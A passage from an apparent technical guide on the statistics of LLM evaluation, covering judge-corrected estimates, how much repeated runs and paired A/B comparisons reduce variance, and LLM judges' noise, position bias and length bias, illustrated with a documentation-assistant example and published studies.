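Here d is the expert's average verdict on the new answers minus that on the old ones, and e is the same difference for the judge, computed once on all the test cases and once on the labelled ones. The estimate remains unbiased even if the judge treats the two versions differently, because the judge's average error on the difference cancels between the two terms in the bracket. However, the correction reduces precision. If the team instead corrects each version with its own 200 labels from separate cases, the standard error of the difference in the running example is 0.041, so the interval extends 8 points either way. Labelling the same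 cases for both versions usually narrows the interval, since a question that is hard for one version is often hard for the other.

### A regression model for judge and version together

In *Skewed Score* (2025), Dubois, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, take a different approach. They fit one Bayesian regression to all the scores, from experts and judges alike. For pass/fail scores the model has the form

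log-odds of a pass = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × version + β₃(grader, version).

The log-odds of a probability q is the logarithm of q/(1 − q). The grader variable is +1 for the judge and −1 for the expert, and the version variable is +1 for one version and −1 for the other. β₁ captures whether the judge is stricter or more lenient than the expert overall, and β₂ captures whether one version scores higher overall. The last term, the interaction, allows a grader to favour one version, so it captures judge error that differs between versions. Fitting the model gives a probability distribution for each coefficient, which shows how certain each effect is.

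The paper demonstrates the method on simulated data. In one example, a researcher has two models answer 50 questions, and both she and a judge score all 100 answers from 1 to 10. The regression correctly finds that the judge is stricter than the researcher and that one model is better than the other. In another example, two judges each come from the same family as one of the models under test. The interaction terms suggest that each judge favours the model from its own family, but the intervals overlap and the paper calls for more data. The framework also handles several experts. It assumes that their individual levels of strictness come from a common distribution, so the estimate for an expert who labelled only a few answers also draws on the other experts' labels. A team with three experts could use this instead of the formulas above, which assume a single set of labels.

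The model can also separate a consistent shift from random disagreement. In another simulated example, agreement between the graders was below zero on Krippendorff's alpha, where zero means chance level. Removing each grader's average strictness and simulating the scores again raised agreement substantially, so most of the disagreement had come from a constant difference in strictness. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* presents the same kind of model as a way to detect and correct several judge biases at once, also on simulated examples.

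In an A/B comparison, the model can find an interaction even when the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both versions. Equal judge errors shrink the difference between the versions, and on the log-odds scale this shrinkage also appears as an interaction. For example, a true rise from 60% to 70% is 0.44 in log-odds, while the judged rise from 66% to 72% is 0.28. A common rule of thumb treats effects within 0.18 log-odds of zero as negligible. At a pass rate of 66%, that is about 4 points, the size of the false gain in the running example, so a team looking for small improvements needs a smaller threshold.

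The regression still needs expert labels on both versions. In a model like this one, with no term linking the two graders' scores of the same answer, leaving the interaction completely free means the judge's scores provide no information about the expert's preference between versions, so the estimate depends only on the expert labels. A prior that pulls the interaction towards zero gives the judge's scores more influence, but it is a softer form of the assumption that judge error is equal for both versions. The prior does make that assumption explicit, and the team can loosen the prior to see how much the answer changes.

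### How many labels a judge can save

With the best weight, the variance of PPI++ simplifies to

θ(1 − θ)/m × [ 1 − ρ² × n/(n + m) ], where ρ² = θ(1 − θ) × J² / [ p(1 − p) ].

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the expert's. The bracket cannot fall below 1 − ρ², however many answers the judge scores. An estimate from m labels and the judge's verdicts is therefore at most as precise as one from m/(1 − ρ²) labels alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased estimator does better when the labels are chosen at random and the verdicts are pass/fail. For the judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, ρ² is 0.385 at a true rate of 60%. With this judge, 200 labels are equivalent to at most 325, and to about 308 with 2,000 judged answers.

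Their main theorem shows that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the expert at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the system is actually right. Such a judge can at best double the value of the labels. This affects any team that improves its system. A judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 could make each label worth up to 5.1 labels when the assistant is right 60% of the time, but at most 1.8 when it is right 95% of the time. Bad answers are then so rare that the judge's false alarms are about as common as the real failures it catches.

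High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will save any expert labels. If 90% of answers are good and a judge accepts 90% of answers at random, it agrees with the expert 82% of the time and its judged rate is correct on average, but J is zero and its verdicts save no labels.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of conversations on which experts had compared models' replies. The possible gain stayed below two, and was often much smaller, except when a leading model judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. The models were from 2024, so the measured values may differ for current judges, but the theorem holds for any judge that meets its conditions.

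A judge that gives a probability instead of a pass or fail provides more information per answer. In the paper's MMLU experiment, this consistently raised the gain, though it stayed below two for models about as good as the judge or better. Making judging easier than answering could help more. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the system under test, the limit rises from two to four. The documentation team could work towards this by giving the judge the correct manual page for each test question, while the assistant has to find that page itself.

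## Repeated-run studies: how many runs and how many test cases

The formulas above treat the judged answers as independent draws. If the documentation team runs its assistant five times on the same 200 questions, it gets 1,000 answers, but the assistant will often repeat its failures on the questions it gets wrong. The 1,000 answers therefore carry less information than single answers to 1,000 different questions. How much less depends on how much the answers vary from run to run and on what the team is measuring. Extra runs often add little precision to a baseline but can make an A/B comparison much more precise.

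### Why one version gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and at a temperature above zero the software draws one at random. A different draw early in an answer can change everything after it. Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, the same prompt often produces different answers from run to run.

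The same request can get different answers because a computer rounds the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the order in fast model-serving code depends on the batch, the group of requests the server processes together, and a changed last digit can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports the same diagnosis from the company Thinking Machines Lab. According to the company, the computation can repeat exactly for a batch of fixed shape, but the shape depends on which other customers' requests arrive at the same moment. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) removed this source of variation by sending requests one at a time. Answers still changed when the server reused stored work from an earlier prompt with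 the same beginning, but they repeated token for token with that cache switched off.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a study by Yuan and colleagues in which infrastructure alone changed results by up to nine percentage points at temperature 0. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation hardly matters for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but is significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8, and that short answers are less affected because they contain fewer tokens. A documentation answer of several paragraphs is therefore more affected than a one-word reply.

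Live search also makes answers vary between runs. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, sent the same questions to four AI search engines up to ten times and compared answers from within 24 hours of each other. On average, 32% to 43% of the sources cited in either answer appeared in both, depending on the product category. The documentation team avoids most of this variation by searching a frozen snapshot of its manual, but an assistant that searches the open web could not.

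### The variance of a baseline

Evan Miller of Anthropic brought the standard statistical treatment of this problem to language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test cases as a random sample from a large population of similar ones and splits the variance of a score in two. Each test case has its own long-run success rate for a given version. Case variance is the variance of those rates between cases. Run variance is the variance between runs on one case, averaged over the cases. With N cases and R runs of each,

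variance of the score = (case variance + run variance / R) / N.

Suppose the assistant always answers 80 of the 200 questions correctly, always gets 40 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 80. Its true rate is 60%. The run variance of a pass/fail score with success rate q is q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for each even-chance question and zero for the rest, so the average run variance is 0.10. The case variance is 0.14. With one run, the standard error of the baseline is √(0.24/200), or 3.5 points. With five runs, it is √(0.16/200), or 2.8 points. Even unlimited runs would leave 2.6 points, because repeating the same questions doesn't reduce the error from sampling only 200 of them.

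The largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance is therefore

1 + run variance / case variance,

which is 1.71 here. In the same example, 1,000 answers from five runs give a baseline as precise as 300 answers to different questions would, and no number of runs could make the 200 questions worth more than 343. The team should use such an effective number, instead of the raw count of judged answers, in the error formulas for the Rogan-Gladen correction and PPI++.

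Lowering the temperature is a poor way to remove run variance. Miller considers true/false questions on which the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The case variance is 1/12 and the run variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so each question becomes always right or always wrong. The run variance disappears, but the case variance rises to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and repeated runs can no longer reduce it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found this pattern in real comparisons on a coding benchmark. Run noise was the larger part at a temperature of 0.8 and case noise was the larger part at 0.2, with a similar total. Changing the temperature can also change the success rate, so the team should test at the temperature its customers will get.

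### These test cases or new ones

Pooling the five runs gives the wrong standard error for both of the questions the team might be asking. The pooled data have 600 acceptances in 1,000 answers, which gives a binomial standard error of 1.5 points.

If the team wants to measure the version's accuracy on these particular 200 questions, only run variance matters, and the standard error is √(0.10/1,000), or 1.0 point. For accuracy on new questions of the same kind, the standard error is the 2.8 points computed above. The pooled interval is about one and a half times as wide as it should be for the 200 questions and little more than half as wide as it should be for new ones. *New Report* (2026), from NIST, the US standards institute, calls the two kinds of accuracy benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, and notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized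 accuracy.

Most teams want to know how the system will do on new questions, since the test questions stand in for what customers will ask next month. Wang gives the example of two models that each give the same answers on every run, one getting 50 of 100 true/false questions right and the other 52. With no run variance, the second model is certainly better on these questions, but another 100 questions could easily reverse the order. Performance on the test questions themselves is the right measure for a fixed list of answers the assistant must get right, such as the steps for restoring a backup.

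To calculate an interval that accounts for new cases, the team averages the runs on each question, which leaves 200 numbers, and computes the standard error from their spread. It can also bootstrap by drawing 200 questions at random with replacement, keeping all runs of each question drawn, and recomputing the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores forms the interval. Indeed's *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026), a guide from the job site's engineers, tested five ways of resampling on simulated data with 200 cases and five runs. Resampling whole cases gave intervals that contained the true value 95.2% of the time, and the simple formula did about as well. Also resampling the runs within each case made the intervals too wide. Taking a majority vote over the runs failed completely, because it measures the accuracy of the vote rather than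 that of a single answer. If a model is right 70% of the time on every two-way question, a majority vote of three runs would be right 78% of the time, but customers who get a single answer would still see 70%.

Test cases can also be related to each other. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that standard errors were three times as large when they accounted for groups of related questions. If 40 of the documentation team's questions are rewordings of ten originals, the team should treat each original and its rewordings as one unit. Otherwise, it will overstate how much evidence it has.

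### How much repetition buys on a coding benchmark

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the ceiling most directly in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site for programmers, with two prompts and five runs per combination, for 15,840 scored runs. LeetCode's own checker, not an LLM judge, decided whether each program passed by executing it on hidden tests. Apart from occasional timing effects, the checker gives the same verdict on the same program, so nearly all the run variance came from the models.

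The summary figures exclude two models with inconsistent settings. For the other 14, the median ceiling was 1.34, ranging from 1.05 to 1.71. Since the width of an interval depends on the square root of the variance, unlimited repetition could narrow the median model's interval by only 14%, and the most variable model's by 23%. The gains are small because, on average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, which left little variation to average away. The median ceiling was similar under the second prompt, at 1.29.

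Pooling the runs made the interval about half as wide as it should have been for new problems, and about twice as wide for the fixed set of problems. Zhou and colleagues ranked the models and compared each with its neighbour, using the same resampled problems for both. They could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs at the 95% level. These included the top three models, as well as GPT-4.1 (59.6%) and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini (59.0%).

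If every additional answer cost the same and new problems were free, a team should always spend its budget on new problems and run each one once. But a good problem takes work to write and check. For a fixed budget, Zhou and colleagues give the best number of runs as

R = √[ (run variance / case variance) × (cost of a new case / cost of one run) ].

On their data, repeating runs becomes worthwhile once adding a new problem takes more resources than about 3.5 runs, and five runs per problem are optimal when it takes as much as about 88 runs. The exact number matters little. Using five runs widens the interval by 1.3% if the optimum is 16, and by 9% if the optimum is between one and two. They conclude that the main reason to repeat runs on this benchmark is to estimate the variance components, which a single run of each case can't separate.

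Zhou and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other setups. They ran the models at a temperature of 0.3, and higher temperatures usually mean more run variance. Their problems were mostly very easy or very hard for a given model, which keeps the ceiling low. They used the most recent problems available instead of a random sample, and all of them required Python code in a single reply. They say that systems with tools, longer conversations or a judge that varies need separate study. The documentation assistant has both a search step and an LLM judge, so the team should reuse the method but measure its own ceiling.

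### Why a comparison gains more from repeated runs

The low ceiling applies to a single version's score. In an A/B comparison, both versions answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. When the team subtracts the two scores question by question, the shared difficulty cancels but the run noise remains, because each version's runs vary independently.

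To see this in the formula, write a for the old version's long-run success rate on a case and b for the new version's. The variance of b − a between cases is

variance of a + variance of b − 2 × covariance of a and b.

If the versions find the same questions hard, the covariance is nearly as large as each variance and little remains. Averaging R runs of each version leaves noise with variance (run variance of A + run variance of B)/R on each case. The paired difference therefore has

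variance = [ variance of case-level differences + (run variance A + run variance B) / R ] / N.

Miller derived this version too, and recommends the pairing as a free gain in precision.

Suppose a new prompt makes eight of the 80 even-chance questions reliably right, while eight questions that the assistant used to always get right become even chances. The average doesn't change. The chance of a correct answer has changed by 0.5 on sixteen questions, so the variance of the case-level differences is 16 × 0.25/200 = 0.02, and each version still has a run variance of 0.10. With one run, the standard error of the difference is √(0.22/200), or 3.3 percentage points, almost the same as for the baseline. With five runs it falls to √(0.06/200), or 1.7 points, and more runs can't bring it below 1.0. Adding runs can now reduce the variance by a factor of up to 1 + 0.20/0.02 = 11, compared with 1.71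 for the baseline.

The smallest gain the team is likely to detect is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, under the usual convention of a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. With 80% power, the test detects a real gain of that size four times in five. The table gives the results for 200 cases, in percentage points.

| Runs per case | Standard error of the baseline | Standard error of the difference | Smallest gain detected with 80% power |
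|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Unlimited | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

These are gains in the judged rate. With a judge whose J is 0.6, a detectable judged gain of 4.9 points requires a true gain of about 8 points.

Pooling also gives the wrong standard error here, but this time it is too large. If the team treats the 2,000 answers as two independent groups of 1,000, it gets a standard error of 2.2 points, when the correct figure is 1.7 for new questions and 1.4 for these questions. A team that pools may therefore be too confident in its baseline score and too doubtful that its changes improved the system.

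Wang measured how often real comparisons behave like this example, using question-level results from many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models. At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, run noise exceeded case noise in most comparisons after pairing. The case part of the standard error was typically less than half the run part on the MATH500 mathematics benchmark, and about a sixth of it for two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on software repair tasks. In the example here, it is just under a third. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, an unpaired comparison between models that are right about half the time needs a difference of about 11 points to be significant. Pairing alone lowers that to 8, and averaging over runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

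Zhou and colleagues found that repeating runs helps little and Wang found that it can help a lot, but the two studies measured different things, so a team could find both patterns in the same data. The ceiling of 1.34 applies to single scores at a low temperature, while Wang's result is mostly about paired differences at higher temperatures.

But the gain depends on how similar the two versions are. In the example, the correlation between their success rates on the same questions is 0.93, which is plausible for a small prompt edit. A new model may succeed on quite different questions. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance of case-level differences would be 0.14, and five runs would lower the standard error only from 4.1 points to 3.0. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, Indeed compared a prompt asking for reasoning with one asking for a direct answer. Across its comparisons, the share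 of the variance in the differences that came from cases ranged from about 0 to 0.9. Repetition removes nearly all the noise at the low end of that range and almost none at the high end. In one comparison, with 1,351 mathematics questions and five runs, Indeed found a difference of 1.0 point, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.6. A documentation team with 200 questions can't expect to detect a gap that small.

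### Agent noise, judge noise and the rest of the pipeline

When an LLM judge scores each new run, the variance between runs includes the judge's randomness as well as the assistant's. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the judge's randomness separately on an Apple benchmark of 258 scenarios, in which AI agents use software tools to carry out requests that involve images. Claude 4.5 Sonnet judges whether the agent succeeded. The researchers ran two models through the whole benchmark three times, with a new simulated user each time, and the success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 points for KIMI 2.6. They then had the judge score one fixed set of recorded conversations from each model three times, and the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points, respectively.

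Ma and colleagues conclude that both kinds of noise are small, which is true relative to the gaps between strong and weak models on their benchmark. A complete rerun includes a new verdict from the judge, so its variance should be the sum of the agent's and the judge's. For GPT-5.4, the judge would account for roughly 60% of that total. For KIMI 2.6, re-judging alone varied more than complete reruns, which can only be chance. Three repeats give a very rough standard deviation, and the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. The figures also leave out case variance. At GPT-5.4's success rate of about 41%, the standard error for new scenarios would be about 3 points, well above either measurement. Even so, the study gives a team reason to check its judge before attributing unstable scores to the assistant. If much of the run variance comes from the judge, scoring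 each answer several times may be cheaper than generating new ones.

Messing extends the same accounting to the whole measurement pipeline, including the judge's prompt wording, temperature and model, which most teams choose once and never vary. In his largest demonstration, three judge models classified 141 answers as safe or unsafe, using five prompt wordings and three temperatures, with eight repeats of each combination. The 50,760 calls cost about $12. Disagreement between judges about which particular answers were safe was the largest component, at 44% of the total variance. Prompt wording accounted for about 4%, and temperature contributed little.

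He then uses the components to predict how precise other designs would be, which statisticians call a decision study. Doubling the number of answers would cut the variance by 39%. Using three judges and three prompt wordings with no repeats would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of the simplest design. Adding all the remaining wordings and repeats would cut it by only another 3%, at 120 times the cost. On MMLU, Messing finds that using three runs per question wastes two-thirds of the budget, and that allocating the same budget by the variance components halves the error.

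These percentages depend on the data. The judges called 94% of the answers safe, so a few borderline cases drove the result, and a different statistical model put the share from judge disagreement at 87% instead of 44%. The MMLU result is about measuring a score, where repeated runs help least. But for any team with an LLM judge, more runs don't reduce an error that the judge repeats every time, including error that differs between the two versions in an A/B comparison. Messing notes that his framework does not yet cover this interaction between the judge and the system under test, so the team still needs expert labels on both versions to find it.

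### From a pilot to a plan

Before it settles on a number of runs, the documentation team can measure its own variance components in a small pilot:

1. Run both versions two or three times on every test question and score each answer once with the frozen judge. Each run has to be a new generation, because a stored reply returned twice would make the run variance look like zero.
2. For each version and question, compute s, the share of runs the judge accepted. The run variance is the average over questions of s(1 − s) × R/(R − 1).
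3. Subtract the old version's share from the new one's on each question and take the variance of these differences over the questions. Then subtract (run variance A + run variance B)/R. The remainder is the variance of the case-level differences.
4. Put these numbers into the formula for the paired difference, multiply the standard error by 2.8, and compare the result with the smallest gain that would justify the change.

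The subtraction in the third step keeps run noise from being counted as variance between cases. With two runs in the running example, the variance of the observed differences would be about 0.12, of which 0.10 is leftover run noise. Without the subtraction, the team would overestimate the variance between cases sixfold and use too few runs per case. In Wang's test on MATH500 with five runs per question, leaving out the subtraction gave a typical error of 70% even with 2,000 questions.

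A pilot of this size gives rough estimates. With 200 questions and two runs, the estimated run variance in the example would be 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.014. The estimated variance of the case-level differences would be 0.02, with a standard error of about 0.02, so the estimate could easily be zero or negative. The team would probably make the same plan anyway, because the smallest detectable gain with five runs would be between 4.0 and 5.6 points if the true value were anywhere from 0 to 0.04. Zhou and colleagues also recommend two or three runs as a pilot, and warn that the pilot's estimate of the ceiling is imprecise.

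The next decision is between more runs and more cases. Turned round, Miller's formula gives the number of cases needed to detect a gain of a given size:

N = 2.8² × [ variance of case-level differences + (run variance A + run variance B) / R ] / gain².

Miller uses it to show that, in a test of 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Both figures are slightly too high because of an arithmetic slip, and his stated assumptions give 12.9 and 6.8. For the documentation assistant, detecting a gain of 3 points would take about 1,920 questions with one run of each version, or about 520 with five. With the existing 200 questions, it would take nearly 70 runs, because 3 points is so close to the floor of 2.8, so the team should write more questions instead. If the smallest gain that matters is 5 points, five runs on the existing questions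 are enough.

In intermediate situations, the best number of runs depends on cost. The formula from Zhou and colleagues also works for a comparison if the team replaces the case variance with the variance of case-level differences and sums both versions' run variances and, separately, their costs per run. In the example, the best number of runs is then √(5 × cost of a new case / cost of one answer), where the cost of an answer includes judging it. If a new case costs as much as 20 answers, the team should use about ten runs for the comparison, but only about four for a baseline alone.

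The team can check its procedure by comparing the current version with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of null test, treating two samples from the same model as if they came from two versions. The documentation team could split ten runs of its current version into two sets of five, then compute the difference and its interval as usual. The true difference is zero, so the interval should exclude zero about one time in 20 over repeated checks. If it does so much more often, the team has underestimated its noise or something changed between the runs.

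Extra runs don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the expert labels. In the earlier PPI++ example, most of the interval's width came from the 200 labels on each version, so going from five runs to ten would hardly change it. The team has to decide whether to spend its next hour of expert time on new test questions or on more labels for the answers it already has.

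## Repeated-judging studies: the judge's own noise and its fixed biases

Part of the variation between runs comes from the judge, and the team can isolate that part by having the judge score the same stored answer many times. If the documentation judge accepts an answer in seven out of ten calls, the variation in its verdicts is noise. The judge might also accept, in all ten calls, an answer that sends customers to a menu option that doesn't exist. This is a fixed error, and making more calls would not remove it.

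Averaging repeated judgments reduces the judge's noise but not its fixed biases. A majority vote tends toward whichever verdict the judge gives more often, even if that verdict is wrong. If the judge accepts an answer in 70% of calls, a majority of 11 calls accepts it 92% of the time, whether the answer is good or bad. Voting therefore changes the judge's sensitivity and specificity, so the team has to score the calibration sample with the same number of calls as the test answers. Recording the share of calls that accept the answer, instead of the majority verdict, reduces the noise without changing the average error rates.

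### How often verdicts change

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Abel Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge pairs of answers to 29 tasks. At a temperature of 1, each model compared each pair 50 times and scored each answer separately 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. On average, 13.6% of the pairwise verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict for that pair. A minority of tasks produced most of this disagreement. The rate for the median task was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge exceeded 20% on eight tasks. One task reached 56%, which is possible because a tie counts as a third verdict. Scores for the same answer also varied between calls, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points.

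Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers that were hard to separate, so ordinary comparisons should be more stable. Yagubyan also shuffled which answer came first. A judge that favours one position changes its verdict when the order changes, so the 13.6% includes both this bias and random noise. Lowering the temperature to 0 cut the rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Yagubyan also paraphrased the judge's prompt on ten of the tasks. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases (ten tasks with two judges), or 25%. Each majority came from only 20 calls, so chance could explain some changes on nearly even pairs. A team that only repeats one prompt can't detect whether its verdicts depend on the wording, however many times it runs the prompt.

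These are two small models from one supplier, released in July 2024 and April 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about a judge that a team would choose at the end of 2026. But newer judges can be noisier if they reason before they answer. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, sent identical prompts to four judges three times. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, which answer directly at temperature 0, changed 2% to 4% of their verdicts between passes, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, which reason first, changed 11% to 15%. GPT-5-mini has no temperature setting, and GPT-OSS-120b samples its reasoning at random even when the temperature is 0.

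Noise mostly affects borderline answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a model that returns the probability that an answer meets a criterion. In five passes over one set of graded answers, about 3% of the model's verdicts changed at least once, and in all of these the probability averaged between 40% and 60%. An LLM judge in the same study repeated its verdict on 71 of 82 items.

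Over many test cases, this noise largely averages out. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, individual verdicts changed between passes, but the share of pairs on which a judge favoured the same position in both orders moved by only 1 to 6 points. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini repeat its judgments ten times on 200 answers per task. The 95% intervals were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, small compared with the full range of scores but similar to the gap between neighbouring models.

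### Repeatable and still biased

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments in total. The benchmarks were MT-Bench (2,391 pairs of chat answers compared by human experts), JudgeBench (350 pairs labeled for objective correctness) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer). They ran every judge at temperature 0 and suppressed built-in reasoning where they could, so the results don't cover judges that reason at length.

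They measured test-retest reliability, a judge's agreement with itself over three to five identical runs, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also measured position bias, the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the answer shown first. The table shows five of the judges.

| Judge | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Verdicts that change with the order, MT-Bench | Verdicts that change with the order, JudgeBench | Kappa with the labels, JudgeBench |
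|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 19.2 points | 19% | 37% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.5 points | 12% | 22% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 4.7 points | 13% | 38% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.8 points | 4% | 2% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.4 points | 4% | 2% | 0.88 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study but also had the largest position bias. A judge that always picked the first answer would have perfect test-retest reliability, so a team that reports only this number could choose a very biased judge.

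Position bias also depends on the task and the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 4.1 points in the MT-Bench comparisons. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) had it compare summaries, it picked the second summary in both orders 794 times and the first in both orders once. Zarei and colleagues reversed the bias by moving the source article. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second on 1%. When the article came last, it picked the first on 7% and the second on 26%. Across four judges and two layouts, the judge favoured the summary next to the article in seven of eight cases. A team therefore has to test its own prompt on its own answers, and repeat the test after replacing the judge, as *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) does for successive model versions.

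Scoring each answer separately avoids position bias between answers, but not other fixed errors. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists, with the correct verdicts known by construction. The judge accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Almost all its errors were therefore wrong acceptances, a bias that repeated calls would not have revealed without the correct verdicts. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so counting errors by line shows a team which part of the rubric to rewrite.

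### Raw agreement and rank changes

On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement with the experts was 34 to 41 points higher than its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, and a raw agreement of 84.9%. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. If the three verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be a third, and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons the experts called ties, while kappa appears to include them. On RewardBench, whose labels have no ties, the average gap was about 10 points.

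The ranking of judges also depended on the benchmark. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places. Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places in the detailed results, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, although the abstract gives the largest shift as 14. MT-Bench separates the judges poorly, with kappas from 0.38 to 0.51, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top four on all three benchmarks. A high rank on a public leaderboard is therefore a reason to try a judge, but the documentation team should choose between candidates on its own validation set.

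### Conflicting evidence on length

Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict, and found it was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They used one pairwise rubric on MT-Bench, and warn that other rubrics or tasks could give a different result.

Zarei and colleagues got a very different result when four models summarised 200 Guardian science articles. The longer summary won about 74% of decided comparisons, with a correlation of about 0.25. When the models had to revise each summary until it was close to a tenth of the article's length, the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57% and the correlation to 0.16. GPT-4o-mini was a judge in both studies, so the choice of judges can't fully explain the disagreement.

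Neither study isolates the effect of length. A longer summary may contain more of the important facts and deserve to win. On MT-Bench, a preference for length would be hard to see if the longer answers were often worse. After Zarei and colleagues equalised the lengths, winning summaries were only about one word longer on average, so something besides length probably contributed to the remaining 57%. The documentation team could test its own judge by padding some rejected answers with sentences that the expert considers useless and checking whether the judge accepts more of them. Even a clear preference for length would distort an A/B comparison only if the two versions wrote answers of different lengths.

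### Swapping the order and allowing ties

The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This cancels out a constant preference for one position but doubles the number of judgments. If the two orders give different winners, the pair has no winner. In Zarei and colleagues' comparisons without a tie option, this happened on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout.

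Allowing ties, with no other change, made the two orders disagree more often in six of eight settings, partly because judges called a pair equal in one order and named a winner in the other. Having the judge first write an analysis of each summary by itself and then compare the two on one criterion at a time, with ties allowed, cut disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging by criterion without the analysis or the tie option. However, this method named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and declared a tie in both orders in 51% to 67%. A judge that called every pair equal would also be perfectly consistent, and Zarei and colleagues had no human labels to check whether the ties were right.

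### Several judgments and explicit criteria

*An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (2026), by Lail of the evaluation company Composo AI, compared the accuracy and cost of several remedies. Each of the 1,753 examples has a question and four answers, one of them correct. The judge scores each answer from 1 to 10, and Lail counts an example as right only if the correct answer alone has the highest average score. The explicit criterion is one sentence for each type of question, such as an instruction to focus on whether the mathematical reasoning is valid. Lail finalized these sentences before running the experiments.

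| Judge | Judgments per answer | Explicit criterion | Accuracy | Cost relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | No | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | Yes | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | No | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | Yes | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | No | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | Yes | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | No | 71.4% | 0.4 |

The baseline cost 1.3 cents per example. Eight judgments cost only about five times as much because the supplier charges for the input once when a single request asks for several outputs. GPT-5.4 already reached 78.4% with three judgments.

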